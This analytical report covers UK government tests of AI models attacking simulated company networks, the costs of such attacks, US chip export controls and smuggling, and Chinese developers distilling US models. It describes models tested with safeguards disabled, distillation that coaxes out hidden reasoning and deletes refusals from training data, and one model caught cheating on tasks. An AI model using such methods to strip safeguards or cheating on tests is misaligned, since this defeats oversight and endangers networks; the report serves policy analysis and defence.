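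Faisal (2026) reports in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* that both models used the same agent software and standard hacking tools, with no internet connection. AISI tested Mythos 5 with its safeguards disabled and Kimi K3.1 Pro as Moonshot offers it, because Kimi refused nothing. AISI allowed 200 million tokens per attempt, twice its limit for "The Last Ones".

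The first range, Doing Life, imitates a small company that has followed basic security guidance. Every machine runs antivirus software, weaker login methods are disabled, and the machines sign their network traffic so intruders can't easily forge it. The model starts inside the network and has to complete 23 steps. Kimi K3.1 Pro averaged 20 steps and Mythos 5 averaged 19. In Doing Life Advanced, the model starts outside the network with no password, and its only way in is a vulnerable website that AISI deliberately exposed. The machines behind the website have current patches, and user accounts have fewer privileges. Mythos 5 got as far as step 21 there.

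The hardest range, Zero Energy, has no planted weakness at all. Both models failed it, but two OpenAI models had already solved it.

| Range | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doing Life | 3 of 10 | 2 of 10 | not reported | not reported |
| Doing Life Advanced | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 | not reported | not reported |
| Zero Energy | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 11 of 11 completed runs | 12 of 12 |

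On simulated networks, Kimi K3.1 Pro made the same jump in performance that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in the spring. AISI concluded that the gap had stayed broadly the same while openly available models had become more capable.

The match may not extend to other kinds of hacking. AISI did not test exploit development this time, which was Kimi K3's weakest area in July. A model can get through the Doing Life ranges by stealing credentials and abusing planted weaknesses, without writing the kind of browser exploit that ExploitBench requires. Kimi K3.1 Pro may also have improved at exploit development, but the ranges don't measure that.

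### What ten attempts can establish

Three successes against two does not show that Kimi K3.1 Pro is the better attacker. For a model that succeeds in 3 of 10 attempts, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 7% to 65%. For 2 of 10, it runs from about 3% to 56%, so the two intervals mostly overlap.

A test with only ten attempts per model can also miss a real difference. Suppose one model's true success rate is 60% and another's is 30%. If each made ten attempts, the weaker model would match or beat the stronger one about one time in eight. And if one model scored 3 of 10, the other would have to score at least 9 of 10 for the difference to be statistically significant (Fisher's exact test, 5% level). "Comparable" therefore means that AISI found no large difference, though there could still be a moderate one in either direction.

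The average number of steps is better evidence of similarity because it includes every attempt, not only the complete successes. The averages of 20 and 19 are close, and performance was also similar on the harder version. But if most runs end at the same difficult step, two models can have nearly the same average and still differ in how often they get past it.

Even in a small sample, one complete attack by Kimi K3.1 Pro on Doing Life Advanced is enough to show that an open model can start outside such a network and take it over. An attacker also doesn't need a high success rate if failed attempts have few consequences. At a true success rate of 30%, ten tries give a 97% chance of at least one success, and at 10% they give a 65% chance. This assumes that the victim doesn't notice the failed attempts. The ranges have no defenders, so they can't show how many tries an attacker would get against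 a real company. Martin's *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (2026) reports that AISI said success on either Doing Life range doesn't necessarily show that a model could break into a well-defended network.

### Zero Energy and the newer US models

The samples on Zero Energy are just as small, but the difference is too large to be due to chance. Even by a cautious estimate, 12 successes in 12 runs imply a true success rate above about 73%, and no successes in 12 runs imply a rate below about 27%.

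AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the range with the security firm SpecterOps, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government agency that advises on cyber defence, reviewed the design. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that the aim was to test whether models could discover and exploit a path nobody had intentionally planted. The OpenAI models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its ranges before. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes. Its median was 15.4 hours, compared with 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

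Zero Energy is easier to attack than a real company network in some ways and harder in others. Nobody was monitoring it, whereas an alert security team would have plenty of time to react to an intruder who needs 15 hours. It also had no cloud services, which most companies now use. It was harder in that specialists had just spent months securing it, which is true of few company networks. An ordinary business has forgotten servers and old passwords that would probably make an attacker's work easier. AISI also tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra with its cyber safeguards off.

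The jump from 0 of 12 to 12 of 12 probably exaggerates the difference in underlying skill. A complete attack requires every step to succeed, so a moderate improvement on each step can turn near-certain failure into near-certain success. If an attack has ten difficult steps, a model that gets through each one 75% of the time completes the attack in about 6% of runs and has about an even chance of failing 12 times in a row. A model that gets through each step 99% of the time completes it in 90% of runs. These numbers are only illustrative, because real models can go back and try another route, but they show why a follower might go from never solving this range to usually solving it within one or two releases.

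The result also does not separate US models from Chinese ones, because Mythos 5 and OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed in the same way as Kimi K3.1 Pro. AISI had not yet reported a Zero Energy result for Anthropic's newest models. The range does show that the leading closed models had moved well past the June level before Kimi K3.1 Pro reached it, since OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and Moonshot released its model in October.

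### What an attack costs to run

Chinese models are cheaper to run than the US models they match, but the gap varies widely. On narrow tasks that both models solved every time, AISI estimated that Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. In the other pair, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, about 45 times as much as DeepSeek V4 Pro at $0.28. These estimates use the developers' advertised prices, but AISI ran the open models through other providers, so actual costs may differ.

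| Model | What the figure covers | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 | One run of 100 million tokens on "The Last Ones" | about $85 |
| GLM-5.2 | The same | $46 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | The same | $1.19 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | One successful run on the Doing Life ranges | about $42 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Median solution of Zero Energy | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Median solution of Zero Energy | $168 |

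Rows for different ranges aren't comparable, because the ranges differ in difficulty and token budget. Making many cheap attempts helps only where success depends partly on luck. If DeepSeek V4 Pro lacks the skill to get past a certain step, its seventieth attempt will fail there just as its first did.

Kimi K3.1 Pro's $42 figure excludes the cost of failed runs. With three successes in ten, an attacker would need a little over three attempts on average for each success. If failed runs cost as much as successful ones, each success would cost about $140 on Doing Life and $420 on the advanced version. Failed runs may well cost more, since a model that never finishes can keep going until its budget runs out. AISI gave no comparable figure for Mythos 5.

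The $42 is also the price of using the model through a hosted service, whose operator could in principle see what customers are doing. Someone who wants no outside party involved has to run the model privately, which takes a lot of memory. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, although it uses only 104 billion at a time. At one byte per parameter, the weights alone take up 2.8 terabytes, more than the processors in a typical AI server can hold in memory. A well-funded criminal group could rent several such servers, but an individual would find a hosted service much cheaper.

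### What the developers claim

Chinese models have tended to look closer to the frontier in their developers' own figures than in outside tests. DeepSeek presented V4 Pro as level with Opus 4.6, but the model performed below that level on both kinds of AISI hacking test. DeepSeek was comparing general ability, not hacking specifically, so its claim could be accurate for coding or mathematics and still mislead anyone who used it to judge the cyber threat.

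Z.ai's GLM-5.3 is harder to judge. Axios described it in August as nearly as good at hacking as its US rivals, while Epoch AI's tests put it six to seven months behind. Both can be right if Axios meant US models that had been on sale for some time, but defenders can't get a date to plan around from "nearly as good". Irregular caught the model cheating on some tasks, so its scores also need checking run by run.

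The best result for any Chinese model, in which Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5, comes from AISI rather than from the model's developer, Moonshot. AISI chose the ranges itself and built them recently, so Moonshot is very unlikely to have trained the model on them. That makes the result much stronger evidence than a score on a public benchmark, even though it rests on only ten attempts.

### Forecasts

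The NCSC thinks open-weight models will probably reach today's closed frontier during 2027. Martin reported that AISI cited this judgement alongside the Kimi K3.1 Pro results. If today's frontier means GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 17 November 2026, an equally capable open model would arrive between mid-March and mid-June 2027, assuming a lag of four to seven months. GPT-6 Astra, which also solved Zero Energy, came out ten weeks earlier, so with the same lag its open equivalent would arrive between early January and early April. Even at the slower pace of 2025, when the lag was six to ten months, an open equivalent of GPT-6.2 Astra would arrive between May and September.

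The NCSC's forecast is therefore cautious. It would fail for GPT-6.2 Astra only if the lag grew to more than 13 months, about twice the upper end of AISI's current estimate. That could happen if Chinese developers ran short of computing power or stopped publishing their best models, or if whatever allowed the Astra models to solve Zero Energy is harder to reproduce than earlier advances. Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open model, repeated one large jump on roughly the usual schedule, but a single case is weak evidence that open models will repeat later jumps as quickly.

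None of this is a forecast that Chinese or open models will become as good as the best US models of the same date. The NCSC's forecast concerns a fixed level of capability, and closed models will have improved further by the time an open model reaches it. AISI's estimates of the lag fell between 2025 and mid-2026, but Kimi K3.1 Pro came about four and a half months after Mythos 5, which is no shorter than GLM-5.2's four-month lag on narrow tasks. Extrapolating the earlier fall would put the lag at zero within a few years, but the December result doesn't support that extrapolation.

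Officials have been more willing to predict what attackers will do with the models. The Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned in June that the transformation of cyber attack and defence would take months, not years. In November the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, said there was a real prospect of an unprecedented rise in cyber incidents in the coming months (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). He expected this because AI can now find and exploit long-tolerated flaws on a huge scale, not because it has invented new forms of attack. By then, experts had seen a surge in discovered flaws but no corresponding rise in attacks that used them. The first open model to match Mythos 5 became available for download that month, so those observations are weak evidence about its effect.

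## Independent development, computing power and chip export controls

A developer can build a model that can hack without copying anyone, because hacking ability comes with better programming ability, as it did for Mythos Preview. A programmer fixing a bug reads unfamiliar code, guesses what went wrong, runs the program on an unusual input and revises the guess. Someone looking for vulnerabilities does much the same work, but with the aim of making the program fail.

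Writing exploits overlaps less with ordinary programming. Taking over a browser requires detailed knowledge of how a program lays out its memory, which most programming rarely involves. Developers can teach a model this through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever led to success. Security tasks suit this method because a simple program can grade the attempts, for example by checking whether the model retrieved a hidden piece of text. Public catalogues of repaired flaws also supply thousands of exercises, because a developer can install the unrepaired version of the software and have the model attack it.

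Realistic networks for practicing long attacks are harder to obtain. AISI and SpecterOps spent five months on a single hardened network. The computing is cheap by comparison. At Kimi K3.1 Pro's price of about $42 per successful run, ten thousand practice attacks would cost roughly $420,000, which any large Chinese developer could afford. A shortage of realistic networks may be one reason open models did worse on AISI's ranges than on its narrow tasks.

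Published work also makes these capabilities easier to reproduce. Carlini and colleagues described the set-up in which Mythos Preview searched for flaws, and anyone can build the same one around another model.

### Small models in good agent software

That arrangement is an example of agent software, the program that gives a model files, tools and instructions and determines how the model's answers are used. If agent software matters more than the model, restricting the best models achieves little.

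Sceptics most often cite evidence from *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, by the start-up AISLE. All eight models that AISLE tried detected a flaw that Anthropic had showcased in the operating system FreeBSD. One of them uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time and costs $0.11 per million tokens. An open model that uses 5.1 billion parameters at a time worked out the core of the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* presented this study and another as a sign that small open models could reproduce most of Anthropic's published analyses.

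However, AISLE had made the task much easier. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that AISLE gave the models the relevant part of the code and hints about what to look for. Mythos Preview had to find the relevant code itself. According to Carlini and colleagues, the run that found the OpenBSD flaw cost under $50, but nobody could know beforehand which of their thousand runs would succeed.

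False alarms are the bigger difficulty. A commenter in the online discussion *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* noted that AISLE's models flagged the flawed code 18 times out of 18, but also raised an alarm in 12 of 18 cases where there was nothing to find. Suppose one function in a thousand contains a serious flaw, and a model with those error rates reads 10,000 functions. It would flag all 10 flawed functions and about 6,660 sound ones, so only one alarm in 667 would be real. The true false alarm rate is uncertain because the sample was only 18 cases, but even a 10% rate would produce about a hundred false alarms for each real flaw.

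*Needles and haystacks*, by the code-scanning company Semgrep, describes a harder test. Semgrep gave five models the whole file containing the OpenBSD flaw and asked each to find the vulnerability, eight times. None produced a completely correct answer. Alibaba's Qwen 3.6-plus came closest, ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The Chinese model named the right function in all eight attempts but presented it as the main finding only once, so it could roughly locate the flaw but did not reliably rank it above less important findings.

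Agent software can help filter out a model's false reports of flaws. If a suspected flaw would crash the program, the software can run the program on an input meant to trigger it and discard the report if nothing crashes. A model that is right one time in fifty is then useful, as long as each check takes little time and computing power. The method works less well for flaws that cause no crash, such as a website showing one customer another customer's records, because the software needs another way to confirm them.

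AISLE's record outside the experiment is better evidence for agent software than the experiment itself. The company has run its own system on live software since mid-2025 and reports finding 15 catalogued vulnerabilities in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. In a reply to the essay *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* on the forum LessWrong, Stanislav Fort of AISLE argued that the company's public record of zero-days matches and sometimes surpasses that of Mythos. An outside company can therefore find serious flaws without Anthropic's restricted model, though not necessarily with a very small one, because a commercial system can use whichever models work best.

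Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 on flaws that Anthropic had already disclosed. The company concluded that the main building blocks were available to anyone, but that making them work reliably was still the hard part. All of these tests were about finding flaws, and none showed a small model producing anything like Mythos Preview's 181 working Firefox exploits. Good agent software therefore looks like a real way to find flaws but, so far, a poor way to exploit them.

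### Why a fixed capability gets cheaper

A leading model is expensive to train at first, but matching its performance gets cheaper each year as chips improve and developers find methods that need less computing. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two consequences. More actors can afford to reach any given level of performance (the access effect), and each actor gets better performance for the same money (the performance effect). The companies with the most computing power therefore tend to reach new capabilities first and can stay ahead while older capabilities spread.

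In hacking, the access effect determines when a less wealthy developer can build a model able to break into a particular kind of network, and the performance effect determines whether defenders with the newest models will already have found the weaknesses that model would exploit.

The cost of running an AI cyberattack can fall quickly. On AISI's Zero Energy range, the median solution cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra, which was released 75 days later. If the cost kept falling at that rate, halving about every eight weeks, the same attack would cost about $17 six months after GPT-6.2 Astra's release. But two models from one company can't establish a trend, and a single improvement may account for the whole fall.

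For training, assume that the cost of reaching a fixed level of capability falls by a factor r each year. A follower with 1/k of the leader's computing budget then reaches the leader's present level after

T = ln k / ln r years.

The rate for frontier training is uncertain, so the table shows a threefold and a tenfold yearly fall.

| Follower's computing budget | Delay if costs fall 3-fold a year | Delay if costs fall 10-fold a year |
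|---|---|---|
| One half of the leader's | 8 months | 4 months |
| One quarter | 15 months | 7 months |
| One eleventh | 26 months | 12 months |
| One hundredth | 50 months | 24 months |

General progress in efficiency could explain the measured lags of four to seven months if the follower had between a quarter and 70% of the leader's computing power. The estimates below show that the gap between the United States and China is probably much larger, so something else must also be helping the followers. They may have more chips than official figures show, they may learn from the leaders' models and publications, or the leaders may put only a small share of their chips into training any one model.

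The formula leaves out the computing that developers use for experiments and failed runs, as well as the possibility that the follower's costs might fall at a different rate from the leader's. Export controls affect both parts of the formula. They reduce the number of chips the follower has, and they keep the follower from benefiting when newer chips make computing cheaper.

### US chip controls in December 2026

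The US began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and has since changed course several times. Becher writes in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* that in April 2025 the Trump administration stopped sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to stay within the limits, and allowed them again three months later. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers and pay 25% of the proceeds to the US, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026).

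Under a rule published in January in the Federal Register (2026), officials now consider licences for the H200 and similar or weaker chips case by case instead of presuming refusal. To qualify, a chip must stay within a limit on memory speed and a total processing performance (TPP) limit of 21,000. TPP combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. The exporter must certify that US customers will not have to wait and that shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed half of the product's US shipments. An independent US laboratory must test the chips, and the buyer must prevent unauthorised customers from using them remotely. Nvidia's stronger Blackwell chips remain off limits.

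Chinese companies could still rent access to Nvidia chips that export controls barred them from buying. The US government reviewed this practice in August. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) described it as legal and linked the review to the release of Kimi K3. On 12 November Reuters reported that Chinese companies were trying to reserve more capacity abroad before the rules changed. Bot Mutiny's *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports* (2026) notes that the story relied on three unnamed people.

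The rules changed a week later, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any overseas data centre that provides large amounts of computing to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Data centres that already serve such customers have until 17 February 2027 to obtain one. Exporters also need a licence for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer belongs to a US company. Stan reported in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026) that countries that tolerate evasion may face penalties such as import restrictions.

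"Large amounts" means more than 12 million TPP. An H200 has a TPP of about 15,800, so a Chinese company can rent around 760 of them at one site before the licence requirement applies. The law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) that the limit also covers "linked" data centres that share their work as a single system. Sites without such links appear to count separately. This is a sensible limit if the aim is to prevent training, because training a frontier model takes many thousands of chips constantly exchanging data, but it does much less to stop a company from running a finished model at a dozen separate sites.

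There are other gaps. The licence requirement depends on what the supplier knows about the final customer, which benefits buyers who can conceal their identity with a shell company. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) write in *No Red Flags*, an article for the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, that a Chinese company may still build a data centre in the United States and use it from abroad.

### Smuggling and enforcement

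In May 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence of anyone diverting AI chips. *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026) recounts that on 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled." The argument is now about how many are being smuggled.

Nanos and colleagues estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. At 1.5 to 2 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and networking, that would be 750,000 to a million chips. Their public evidence is trade data. China reports importing 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan reports exporting to China, because China classifies servers by where they were made, while Taiwan classifies them by their next destination. Servers shipped through Malaysia or Indonesia therefore appear as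 trade between Taiwan and China only in the Chinese figures. Servers on those routes cost $350,000 to $450,000 on average, which is far too much for ordinary servers.

The prices are the most persuasive evidence, since the 75-fold difference also includes ordinary servers that anyone may sell to China. Public trade statistics account for about $11 billion of suspicious shipments in 2026. The larger estimate rests partly on data that SemiAnalysis sells to subscribers, so outsiders can't fully check it.

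Enforcement has become stricter. Federal prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion of servers to China. Nvidia said it would make smaller cloud companies verify who uses its chips and where, according to *Nvidia touts new export control as Huang readies for US Congress hearings* (2026). Sellers of Nvidia chips have gone further, telling cloud companies they will get no chips if they rent any capacity to Chinese firms, as Stan reported in *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (2026). The research firm SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of cloud business delayed or cancelled since the November rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). Fear of penalties may be restricting Chinese access more than the rule requires, at least for now.

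### The allegation against Moonshot

In July, days after the release of Kimi K3, the White House science director Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of using banned chips to build it. He wrote that Moonshot had "acquired GB300-equipped servers" and had used GB300s in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". The GB300 is one of the Blackwell products that the US does not allow Nvidia to sell to Chinese firms. Kratsios also accused Moonshot of distilling one of Anthropic's models. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed with the White House's approach and said that the US should embrace Chinese AI, not ban it (Stan, 2026, *White House*), but his remarks don't settle where Moonshot trained the model.

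The law treats buying the servers differently from renting time on them. The US had barred Chinese companies from buying GB300 servers without a licence, even if the servers never entered China. Using somebody else's GB300s in Thailand was the kind of rental that many lawyers and companies had considered legal. Morrison Foerster calls the November rule's statements about the legality of earlier rentals of this kind "contestable". Kratsios's word "likely" also matters, because access to the chips does not prove that Moonshot used them to train Kimi K3.

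If the allegation is true, export controls failed to keep the best chips from Moonshot, so Kimi K3 is weak evidence of what a developer can achieve under effective controls. If it is false, Kimi K3 is strong evidence that the controls don't hold Chinese developers back by much. The same uncertainty applies to Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot released a month before the November rule took effect.

### What chips limit

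Chip shortages affect training the most. A developer that wants to reach a new level of capability needs a very large cluster of connected chips for weeks or months, plus more computing power for the experiments beforehand. It can't easily replace that cluster with small groups of chips rented in different countries.

Serving customers also takes many chips, but they need not be in one place. SemiAnalysis expects Chinese developers to move training to China and run their finished models abroad, according to AIAIAI.FYI. A developer short of chips may have to charge more or turn users away, which leaves it less revenue to spend on its next model. A chip shortage of this kind slows the spread of capability indirectly, over a longer period.

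An attacker needs relatively few chips to run a frontier model. Kimi K3's 2.8 terabytes of weights fit on 20 H200s with 141 gigabytes of memory each, so one copy needs three standard eight-chip servers. The 760 chips that a Chinese company can rent at one site without triggering the new rule could hold about 30 copies. If each copy ran 40 agents at a time, 1,200 agents could work continuously. The number of agents per copy is only a guess, but no plausible figure would make chips a serious obstacle to a state that wants to attack hundreds of organisations.

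A chip shortage may hurt defenders more than attackers. An attacker can stop after finding one way in, while a defender has to search all of its software and then test the repairs. A country with few chips could therefore have enough for its hackers but too few to check the systems of its hospitals and power companies. Export controls could make Chinese networks less secure without greatly reducing the number of Chinese attacks.

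Once a developer publishes a model's weights, chip export controls no longer limit who can use it. A criminal group outside China can run a Chinese model on US chips that it rents or buys legally. The controls' effect on preparation time therefore depends mainly on whether they delay the first training of a capable model.

### The argument for a 12 to 24 month lead

Anthropic believes that export controls could delay Chinese developers a great deal. Its essay *2028*, published in May 2026, says that the US and its allies may be able to "lock in a 12-24 month lead" over China if they act now. The essay proposes stricter action against smuggling and offshore computing, tighter limits on chipmaking equipment, and measures against distillation. The predicted lead therefore depends on restricting both access to chips and distillation, and the essay includes no estimate of how much either would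 achieve alone.

The case rests on the difference in computing power. Anthropic cites an analysis that found Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, would produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. China lacks the most advanced lithography machines and can't make high-bandwidth memory in large quantities. If the US tightened its restrictions, it would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector, according to another study Anthropic cites. In the simple model above, a follower with an eleventh of the leader's computing power would be 12 to 26 months behind, which is close to Anthropic's range. The essay gives no calculation for that range, but this one shows that it is at least reasonable if the ratio between national totals also holds for single training runs and China can't close the gap in other ways.

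A US lead of 12 to 24 months would be a very large change from the measured lag. AISI estimated in February that the leading models' time horizon, the length of the tasks they can handle, doubles every 4.7 months. If that continues, the best US models could handle tasks about six times as long as the best Chinese models could with a 12-month lead, and 34 times as long with a 24-month lead. At the measured lag, they could handle tasks 1.8 to 2.8 times as long.

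One objection is that Chinese models have stayed close to US models through four years of controls, and the lag measured by AISI shrank between 2025 and mid-2026. Anthropic replies that Chinese developers kept up by evading the controls and copying US models. It cites reports that DeepSeek trained its latest model on banned chips and that Alibaba and ByteDance trained theirs on restricted chips in Southeast Asia. It also cites executives at Chinese AI companies who call the shortage of computing power their main constraint. These statements are somewhat credible because the executives have little reason to advertise a weakness, though they may hope Washington will relax the rules.

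Anthropic's explanation is plausible but hard to disprove as it stands, because a short lag counts as evidence of evasion and a long one would count as evidence that the controls work. Anthropic also competes with the companies that the controls would hold back, so its forecast deserves the same caution as benchmark scores that a developer reports for its own model.

Critics also argue that the controls help China build its own chip industry. Castellano (2026), in *U.S. Export Controls Create a $70 Billion Opening for Nvidia's Chinese Competitors*, writes that the restrictions may be helping Huawei, Cambricon and other Chinese chipmakers in a way that subsidies never could. Anthropic answers that China's main subsidy programmes began years before the controls and have not closed the gap. This is a good reply to the claim that the controls caused China's ambitions, but a weaker one to Castellano,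 because a ban on the best foreign chips gives Chinese companies a reason to buy domestic ones that factory subsidies don't. Castellano could be right over a decade, but for the next year or two Anthropic's production figures matter more, since extra orders don't help Huawei if it can't make enough chips or memory.

Anthropic argues that the side with more chips should discover more of the methods that make AI development efficient, because finding them takes experiments that need computing power. This is a better answer to the idea that scarcity will force Chinese developers to invent such methods. The advantage could compound as AI does more of the research. But methods are harder for a company to keep to itself than chips, and followers benefit whenever a leader publishes a method or a researcher changes jobs.

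The most useful evidence would be a record of which chips each Chinese developer used and how many. If Anthropic is right, the developers with the least computing power should lag the most. If a model trained entirely on Huawei chips, without copying from a US model, were only four to seven months behind, that would be very hard to reconcile with Anthropic's argument. The critics' case about domestic chips would also become much stronger if Huawei's production rose well above the 2% of Nvidia's output forecast for 2027.

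The November rule should reduce access to offshore chips from February 2027, which makes it a partial test of chip controls. The effect will take time to appear because Chinese developers can keep training on the chips already in China, and the case-by-case H200 licences may add to that supply. If the recent lag holds, an open model should match GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy between March and June 2027, whereas a 12-month lead would put the match in November 2027 or later. A match by June would show that the new restrictions had not worked quickly, but it would not refute Anthropic's claim about 2028, which can be tested only on models trained after the existing chips have aged.

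## Copying and theft from US models

Chip supplies alone don't easily explain how Chinese developers stay within months of US ones. Anthropic and the US government argue that copying explains much of the rest. The usual method is distillation, or training one model on another's outputs. A copier only has to send the other model questions, without breaking into anything. Stealing a model's weights would yield far more, but the public accusations of 2026 are almost entirely about distillation.

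### How distillation works

Distillation is an ordinary technique. Toner (2026) told the Senate Judiciary Committee in April that Google distils its fast, cheap Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models, and that academics often distil commercial models for research. The dispute is over companies that distil models secretly, on a huge scale and against the supplier's terms.

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, but a Chinese developer that wants to copy it can buy access from proxy services, known in the trade as transfer stations. These services open thousands of accounts under false identities, pay with fake or stolen cards, or use access keys stolen from real customers. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), one network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed requests used for copying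 with those of unrelated customers.

The developer then sends the model large numbers of prompts. Many are problems to solve, while others are requests to write new exercises or grade another model's answers. The most valuable material is the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. US companies usually hide or summarise this, so copiers try to make the model repeat it in its visible answer.

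The last step is training. In the simplest version, the student model learns to predict the teacher's text one token at a time. If the teacher answered prompt x with the tokens y₁, y₂, … yₙ, training adjusts the student to reduce

L = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁),

where p is the probability the student gives to the token the teacher actually wrote. A company distilling its own model can also use the probabilities the teacher gave to every other token, which contain much more information. An outsider sees only the text and so needs many more examples. Grading allows the student to go beyond imitation, because the teacher's scores can guide reinforcement learning.

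Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), an issue brief from an industry body, lists the abilities that copiers usually want: mathematics and science, programming and tool use, image analysis, and general reasoning. How well these transfer depends partly on how many answers the copier collects and how much computing power it has. Safeguards transfer badly because the copy doesn't learn filters that sit outside the original model, and the copier can delete refusals from the data before training. The copy also tends to be less capable than the original. Kratsios, the White House science director, acknowledged this in an April memo that accused Chinese companies of copying, according to Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

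### What US developers have disclosed

In February Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, another Chinese AI company, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. In September Anthropic (2026) described campaigns by seven Chinese developers. Alibaba's campaign was about nine times the size of the three reported in February combined.

| Developer | Exchanges disclosed in February | Exchanges disclosed in September | Period of the September figure |
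|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | none | over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Z.ai | none | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | none | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | no figure | |

SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors. MiniMax used a shell company to set up its own proxy service. The service sold access only to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, not MiniMax's own, so Anthropic concluded that it was meant to collect training data.

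Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day. Each request included a fixed instruction that made Claude write its reasoning into the visible answer, and Anthropic says Alibaba used the results to train three generations of Qwen. Anthropic had already complained to two senators, in a letter dated 10 June, of 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June through almost 25,000 accounts (Freifeld, 2026, *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*). Even if all of those exchanges fell in May and early June, about 120 million of the later total came in the next eight weeks, or more than 2 million a day. Either Alibaba copied much faster after the letter, or Anthropic later recognised traffic it had missed.

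Moonshot and DeepSeek also passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as their own models' work, according to Anthropic. Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests in ten days through 5,380 accounts. That is fewer than six a day per account, which looks like ordinary use unless someone connects the accounts. Both companies saved exchanges for training. They also exposed their customers' secrets, including live passwords for a Russian government database, to a US company.

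Relaying can also distort tests of these models, because a test run through the developer's own service could partly measure Claude. Irregular avoided this by running its own copy of Kimi K3. Nobody has suggested that Moonshot relayed the government institutes' tests, and Kimi K3's low scores make it unlikely.

Other US companies have made similar accusations. In February OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect US models' outputs automatically and hidden where their requests came from, according to The News. Google reported a single campaign of more than 100,000 requests against Gemini, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*. On 30 September OpenAI linked part of another campaign to people associated with Moonshot, but Johnson (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption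 bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI gave no hard evidence for the link.

The US government backed the accusations on 8 September in a joint advisory by the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which The Next Web summarises in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. The agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, Z.ai and the start-up StepFun of copying US models, and listed which models each had targeted. They alleged, for instance, that Z.ai had taken billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by the middle of 2026. They thought the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns but did not accuse it of directing them.

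### The replies, and what outsiders can check

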